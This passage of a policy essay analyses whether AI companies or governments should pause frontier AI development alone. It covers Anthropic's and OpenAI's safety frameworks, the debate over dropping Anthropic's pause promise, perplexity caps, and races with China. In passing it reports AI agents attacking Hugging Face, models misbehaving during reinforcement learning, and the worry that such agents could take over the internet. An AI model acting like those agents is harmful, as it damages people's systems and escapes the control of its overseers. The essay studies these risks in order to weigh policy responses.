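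OpenAI's clause on rivals looks more like the one that Anthropic abandoned. It appeared in April 2025 in the second version of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy on severe risks. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

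*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the rules was on its way. When OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking, it still linked to the 2025 framework.

The companies' rules differ most when nobody is sure what rivals are doing.

| What the company knows | Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Anthropic since February 2026, for highly capable models | OpenAI's 2025 framework |
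|---|---|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until it can argue that the risk is contained, or the lead is gone | Keep its requirements |
| A level rival lacks comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards | No duty to delay | May adjust its requirements after the rival releases its system |
| It can't tell | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | No duty to delay | Keep its requirements |

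Anthropic's old policy let it relax only if it had evidence that a rival was careless. Now it has to wait only if it has evidence that rivals are behind or careful. AI companies reveal little about unreleased models, so such evidence will often be missing, and in those cases the new policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait. This change in the default may matter more than the promise's dependence on rivals, which already existed in 2024.

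### A broken promise or an honest one?

Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and he thinks this made it easier for people worried about AI to accept jobs at the company. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, partly agreed. He wrote that the first policy and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement.

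The timing also looks bad for Anthropic. Two weeks before it dropped the promise, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of the company's thresholds for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that people need to be able to rely on a commitment even when circumstances are unfavourable.

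Still, Thomas said that staff had been discussing something like the new policy since January 2025, so the change was probably not a sudden reaction to one model. That also makes it unlikely that Anthropic was responding to Hegseth, who gave the company his ultimatum on the day version 3.0 came out.

Williams and Freund defend the change, although their first reaction was negative. They think Anthropic had three options once it could no longer meet its own requirements: pause and fall behind, keep the promise on paper and use the exception, or drop the promise and say why. They think the second would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding, and that the third was best. They had never expected Anthropic to pause. They also value the regular risk reports Anthropic now publishes, because these cover some models it uses only internally.

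They are still seriously worried that other companies might use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return. They are also concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. And they argue that if Anthropic can't promise to pause because of competition, it should campaign harder for laws that bind everyone.

Even Anthropic's critics mostly agree that it was better to withdraw the promise openly than to break it quietly later. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable", and Mowshowitz thanked the company for its honesty. But withdrawing the promise openly still makes later promises less credible. A public promise constrains a company only if the company would suffer for breaking it, and Anthropic has prospered since February. "Endorsing race logic and the impossibility of cooperation has its consequences,"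 Mowshowitz wrote, and he expects the change to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

The defence also doesn't explain why the alternative to an open-ended pause had to be so weak. Anthropic could have made a smaller promise that didn't depend on rivals, like the 14-day wait it announced in November. Williams and Freund had suggested other modest commitments, including minimum spending on Anthropic's safety goals.

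Mowshowitz wrote that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period to its own significant disadvantage. The six-week delay that began in November is the closest Anthropic has come to such a pause. It is debatable whether six weeks is "extended", but the company has now delayed more training without a promise to pause than it is known to have delayed while it had one.

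### Limits for everyone

By late 2026 OpenAI was also seeking restraint that its rivals would share. At a staff meeting in September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies, according to Siddiqui. On 30 November he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one.

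Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. They argued that rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and said that OpenAI's pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

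They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, so a cap on ability would set a minimum perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for the measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He published OpenAI's own figures, although he acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

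Anthropic answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in return and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he thought loss was a poor basis for a limit. Loss measures a model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning has taught it to write code or solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan also argued that companies could easily game the measure and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which both companies had partly paused in the summer after their models misbehaved.

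Some evidence supports his first objection. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that, among models anyone can download that had the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of ability rose about half as fast over time as the best scores overall. If that also held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially if a cap left companies with no other way to improve their models.

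The exchange resembles the small first steps that Osgood recommended to governments. OpenAI gave its competitors something useful without being promised anything in return, and its closest rival did the same within two weeks. Comparable perplexity figures could also make Anthropic's conditional commitments easier to apply, because they would help show whether it was clearly ahead. But perplexity depends on the text a model has to predict, so companies would need to test their models on the same text. It also doesn't measure safeguards, so Anthropic couldn't use it to judge whether its competitors were being careful.

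## Do the conditions that made stopping alone acceptable hold for AI?

The governments, scientists and firms that stopped alone usually had something that made stopping easier, such as another weapon or product. Seven such conditions recur in the past cases, although no case met all of them. The table gives an example of each and a short answer on whether it held for AI at the start of December 2026.

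| Condition | Past case | AI company | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little value given up | Nixon's advisers expected little military use from germs | Yes for weeks, no for years | Yes for weeks, no for years |
| A fallback | The United States kept its nuclear weapons | Existing models, for some months | Nuclear weapons, unless AI can overcome them |
| A substitute to sell | Spray-can makers switched propellants | No | Matters only for its companies |
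| A few funders or gatekeepers | One laboratory supplied the plasmid that biologists needed in 1974 | Investors, who mostly want speed | Chip controls, for the United States |
| Low replacement | PFOS in Americans' blood fell after 3M stopped making it | No, except for the company's own accidents | Uncertain, because Chinese developers build on American models |
| A secure lead | Bush cut tactical nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union was breaking up | No, about a month | Three to seven months for the United States, none for China |
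| Rivals can see the stop | Outsiders could detect nuclear tests | Partly, at Anthropic | Barely |

For both companies and states, a halt of a few weeks meets these conditions much better than one of several years. But a few weeks may be far too short to make AI safe.

### What a company would give up

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its repeat sales, at more than $65 billion. CVS still had its pharmacies when it gave up about $2 billion a year in sales, but Anthropic has no other large business.

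A company that stops training can still sell its existing models, so it does have a fallback. That fallback lasts only until competitors offer something as good for less, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, are catching up within months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. StanislavKrym, replying to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, used a different index and got six months for the same model. On either figure, if a company didn't improve its models for half a year, its customers could download one as good as those it sells.

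AI also has no safer substitute like the chlorine-free spray can. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on its own staff's work and none met its standard for an employee. Customers therefore have good reason to want better models. Much of what they want, such as the ability to work for days without supervision, would also make a model more dangerous if it escaped control.

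A short delay costs much less. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on 30 November, the day Amodei announced that the company had postponed training its next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). This suggests that the delay didn't alarm investors, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

Investors might react differently to a longer halt. Anthropic's new 14-day wait before using a model to develop its successors is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended, which The Straits Times sees as a sign of pressure from investors. That is a little unfair, because he recommended the longer period as a law for every company, and a company loses less ground by waiting when its competitors have to wait too. But investors do have a lot at stake, since roughly 40% of the American stock market now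 depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios. AI companies depend on people who will lose money if progress slows, unlike the biologists of 1974, who depended on a government agency that wanted them to be careful.

### What one company's pause would change

If the leading company stops alone, it can directly delay the frontier by at most roughly the length of its lead, because the second company will then reach the same point. That lead is currently very short. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, before the November releases, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI found that an eight-point gap between closed and open-weight models corresponded to a lag of about four months. At that rate,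 a two-point gap would correspond to about one month. Newer models from the same two companies now top the index.

A report summarised by Fudan University recommends a joint, verified pause, on the grounds that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its safety aims. Like Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, this is more convincing about misuse than about accidents.

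Partial pauses change even less. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Measure | Median delay to fully automated AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout rapid AI progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027, applied to every improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

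The group's model suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

If that is right, the delay also hurts Anthropic much less than Amodei implied when he called six weeks "very substantial". A company that loses a few days of progress loses only a few days of its lead, though it may lose some sales if its next model comes out later. The sacrifice shrinks along with the benefit, so a pause can be easy to accept because it does so little.

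A pause might still matter if other companies followed, but they would need to know it was real. In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that each frontier developer give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called such access the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, assess its models and practices. The following month, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which competitors could hardly have learned on their own.

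Evaluators with this access could probably also tell whether a company had been ready to train a model when it announced a delay. So far, though, the access only makes Anthropic easier to check, and having METR staff there doesn't help OpenAI verify a pause at Google. Amodei writes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry, which would help if companies took them.

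### What an American pause would change

If every American company stopped, the nearest rivals would be Chinese, and the lead would be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* adds to the two estimates for Kimi. It finds that the best open-weight model for hacking, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier. These comparisons cover only released models, and Anthropic has recently held back some of its own, so the real gap may be wider.

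Abu Baker concludes that the United States could slow down for a month without losing its lead. That seems right on any of these figures, but such a short slowdown would not achieve much.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that a country with more computing power could slow down and still outpace a rival later, because as AI takes over more of the research, having more chips in effect means having more researchers. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. On this view, the gap in months between the two countries' models understates the American advantage.

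Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs apart. If four American companies each had a quarter of the country's computing power, each would have more than twice China's total. Pooling would therefore not easily erase the American lead in computing power, but that lead depends on export controls. Brookings, the Washington think tank, attributes China's shortage partly to those controls, along with weaker domestic chips and less capital. It finds that Chinese developers have responded by getting more out of the chips they have. A long American pause would give them time to use their chips even more efficiently and to build better ones.

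How fast China would catch up during a pause is a different question from how far behind it is now, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*. They separate the capabilities China gets from its own chips, data and researchers from those it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage or distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one). If American companies stopped producing stronger models, Chinese developers would have less to learn from.

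Suppose Chinese developers are four months behind American ones and half of their progress comes from American sources. If a pause cut off all of that, they would need eight months to catch up instead of four. If only a quarter of their progress came from American sources, they would need a little over five. These numbers are invented, and the true effect would probably be smaller, because smuggled chips would keep working and Chinese developers could still distil the American models already on sale. *America First* suggests that an American slowdown might slow foreign laboratories too, but admits that this is speculation and calls for research into how much each foreign release depends on American models.

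Even eight months is less than most proposals for making AI safe require. Amodei thought in September that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very low. An American pause could therefore provide only part of the time either of them wants, unless China slowed down too.

The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States stop AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The size of the American lead limits how long the United States could wait for China to respond. Gorbachev responded to Bush's nuclear cuts in eight days in 1991, but the United States had earlier refused for 19 months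 to join Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing, and that is much longer than the American lead in AI.

China would also have to believe that the pause was real. *America First* points out that companies can slow their public releases without slowing their internal work much. The essay presents this as a way to keep the American lead, but it also makes China less likely to reciprocate. Officials in Beijing might be unable to tell for months whether the US had paused or was secretly speeding up.

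### What a Chinese pause would change

A Chinese pause would mainly affect the American debate, because Bessent and others could no longer point to China as the reason not to slow down. It would also reduce misuse, because there would be fewer powerful models that anyone can download. It would not directly delay progress at the frontier, because China isn't at the frontier.

Grace pointed out in 2022 that if only fear of China keeps the United States from restraining AI, then China is in a very good position to reduce the danger, because it could propose a mutual slowdown and expect the United States to agree. But fear of China may not be the only obstacle. American companies are also racing each other, and a government that wanted military dominance would be glad to see its rival stop.

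China would also take a bigger risk than the United States by pausing alone, because it is behind. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard should pause alone only if it thinks catastrophe is many times worse than winning is good. American officials could see that Chinese companies had stopped releasing models, but they might suspect that the army had taken over the research. That suspicion would be hard to dismiss after Biopreparat, the nominally civilian Soviet agency that hid a biological weapons program.

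### If AI endangers whoever builds it

The best argument for stopping AI development is that nobody wins by building a system that destroys its builder. Grace compares this to eating sand, which people avoid without a treaty because hardly anyone would benefit from it. If powerful AI would be bad for whoever builds it, accurate information might be enough to stop people from building it.

Grace also reports her friends' reply that if there is any hope of surviving, and a rival is going to build AI anyway, it is worth racing so that the better side wins in the futures where people survive. She doubts that foreign values are much worse than local ones once people have vast intelligence to help them. Her friends answer that the rival might be more foolish and permanently fix a badly thought-out version of what it wants.

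Whether a government should stop alone depends on how much it prefers its own success to a rival's, how likely it is to win, and how much racing raises the risk of catastrophe. Suppose it values its own safe success at 1, a rival's at 0.8 and a catastrophe at 0. If it stops, the rival goes ahead with a 20% chance of catastrophe, so stopping is worth 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). If it races, it has an even chance of winning, so a safe outcome is worth 0.9 on average. It should then race only if the chance of catastrophe in a race is below about 29%.

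If it values the rival's success at only 0.2, stopping is worth 0.16, and racing is better even if it raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 70%. Someone who thinks life under the rival would be nearly worthless can justify almost any risk this way.

The example also exposes a gap in the argument from danger. If the rival will continue, the case for stopping depends on how much danger the second racer adds. If the government's racing adds no risk and takes few resources, the government does better by racing whether the total risk is 20% or 90%.

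A second AI project could easily add a lot of risk. Two projects can have twice as many accidents, and each has less time for precautions when the other is close behind. In September Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A country's own project could do this damage to the country even without a rival. But the country would survive damage on that scale, so the prospect is a weaker deterrent than the certain ruin in Grace's "suicide race".

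### Preventive war

A state on course to win the race safely might still suffer if its rivals attack before it finishes. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what could happen if other governments came to believe that American AI would give the United States the power to threaten their survival. They doubt that AI will necessarily give anyone such power, but fear of it could still lead a government to attack, even at the risk of nuclear war. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is.

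Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean that the United States would go on to build powerful AI instead of stopping, but would persuade its adversaries that it wouldn't use that AI to threaten their existence. Patell and Guest mention not building superintelligence as an alternative but leave it aside.

They find such a promise hard to make credible. A government that intended to break the promise could keep it until its AI was ready. By then, the gains from breaking it would be enormous and other countries would be too weak to punish the government. American voters might not object either. Even a sincere promise might not last, because governments change and leaders may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach.

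Patell and Guest are more hopeful when adversaries are unsure of the facts. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that such dominance is possible, a 50% chance that the United States will achieve it if so, and a 40% chance that it would then use it to destroy its rivals. The combined risk of destruction is 10%. The United States could lower that risk without proving its good intentions. If its promises halved the 40% figure, the combined risk would fall to 5%, which might be low enough to make war look like the worse choice.

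Stopping visibly would reduce a different part of the same risk, the chance that the United States obtains such power at all. This avoids the main weakness of a promise about use, since a government can't misuse a system it hasn't built. But it works only while the stop lasts and adversaries can see it. The stop might also need to include private companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power.

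The risk of preventive war therefore gives a leading state a reason to slow down that the case for racing leaves out: a bigger lead can make the leader less safe. The same risk gives China little reason to slow down, because other states are unlikely to start a war to stop a country that is half a year behind, unless the leader has already paused and sees China catching up.

### The case for staying in front

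Nixon's advisers could give up biological weapons because they thought them nearly useless. Hardly anyone thinks AI is nearly useless. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for its use, and that democracies have an advantage in computing power that they will keep unless they squander it.

The military part of this argument is hard to answer with past cases. The people most afraid of losing the AI race think AI could make nuclear weapons redundant. If they are right, the nuclear fallback that helped Nixon would fail when the United States needed it. Patell and Guest note that AI would have to overcome a series of demanding technical obstacles to do this, since even a few surviving missiles could do unacceptable harm. As long as that remains true, a nuclear-armed state that fell behind in AI would probably keep its independence,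 though it would lose a great deal.

The ease of copying AI could count for or against stopping alone. It shortens any lead, so others would soon catch up with a state or company that stops. But if followers rely on copying, a leader that continues also speeds up its rivals. The Soviet biological weapons programme borrowed heavily from American research, and Chinese developers borrow from American models today. People who emphasise how much China copies should therefore expect an American pause to slow China down more, though perhaps not by enough.

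Besides fearing authoritarian states, Amodei wants to stay in front so that he can influence safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that recruits often choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that a leader can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

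Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a poor trade because Anthropic encourages other companies to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, and he considers its safety standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, which Amodei concedes. He also suspects that some applicants praise whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much that practice matters to recruits.

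Amodei's story is plausible for practices that demand little of a company, such as publishing a framework or admitting evaluators. It is much less clear that rivals would copy a long halt to attract a few recruits. Karpf reports that both Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September proposal to slow down, but praising an industry-wide proposal required no sacrifice from either. A company that fell a year behind would also have less to offer recruits, so the worry about losing influence is another argument against a long pause but not a short one.

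### Danger or rivals?

Some of these disagreements are mainly about how likely a catastrophe is. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. If Amodei came to share that doubt, his objection to stopping would be much weaker, even if he learned nothing new about China.

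Parrack and those who fear that any slowdown would hand China the lead disagree about how quickly China would catch up, and they could still disagree about this even if both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. Better evidence could narrow the disagreement fairly soon. For example, if American companies managed to block distillation, researchers could see whether Chinese progress slowed.

A state or firm that becomes more afraid of AI has more reason to want both sides to stop. But if it also thinks its rival is reckless, it has more reason to fear what the rival will do if left to continue alone. Whether that fear justifies racing depends on whether racing would make the rival less likely to finish first, or would only make everyone hurry.
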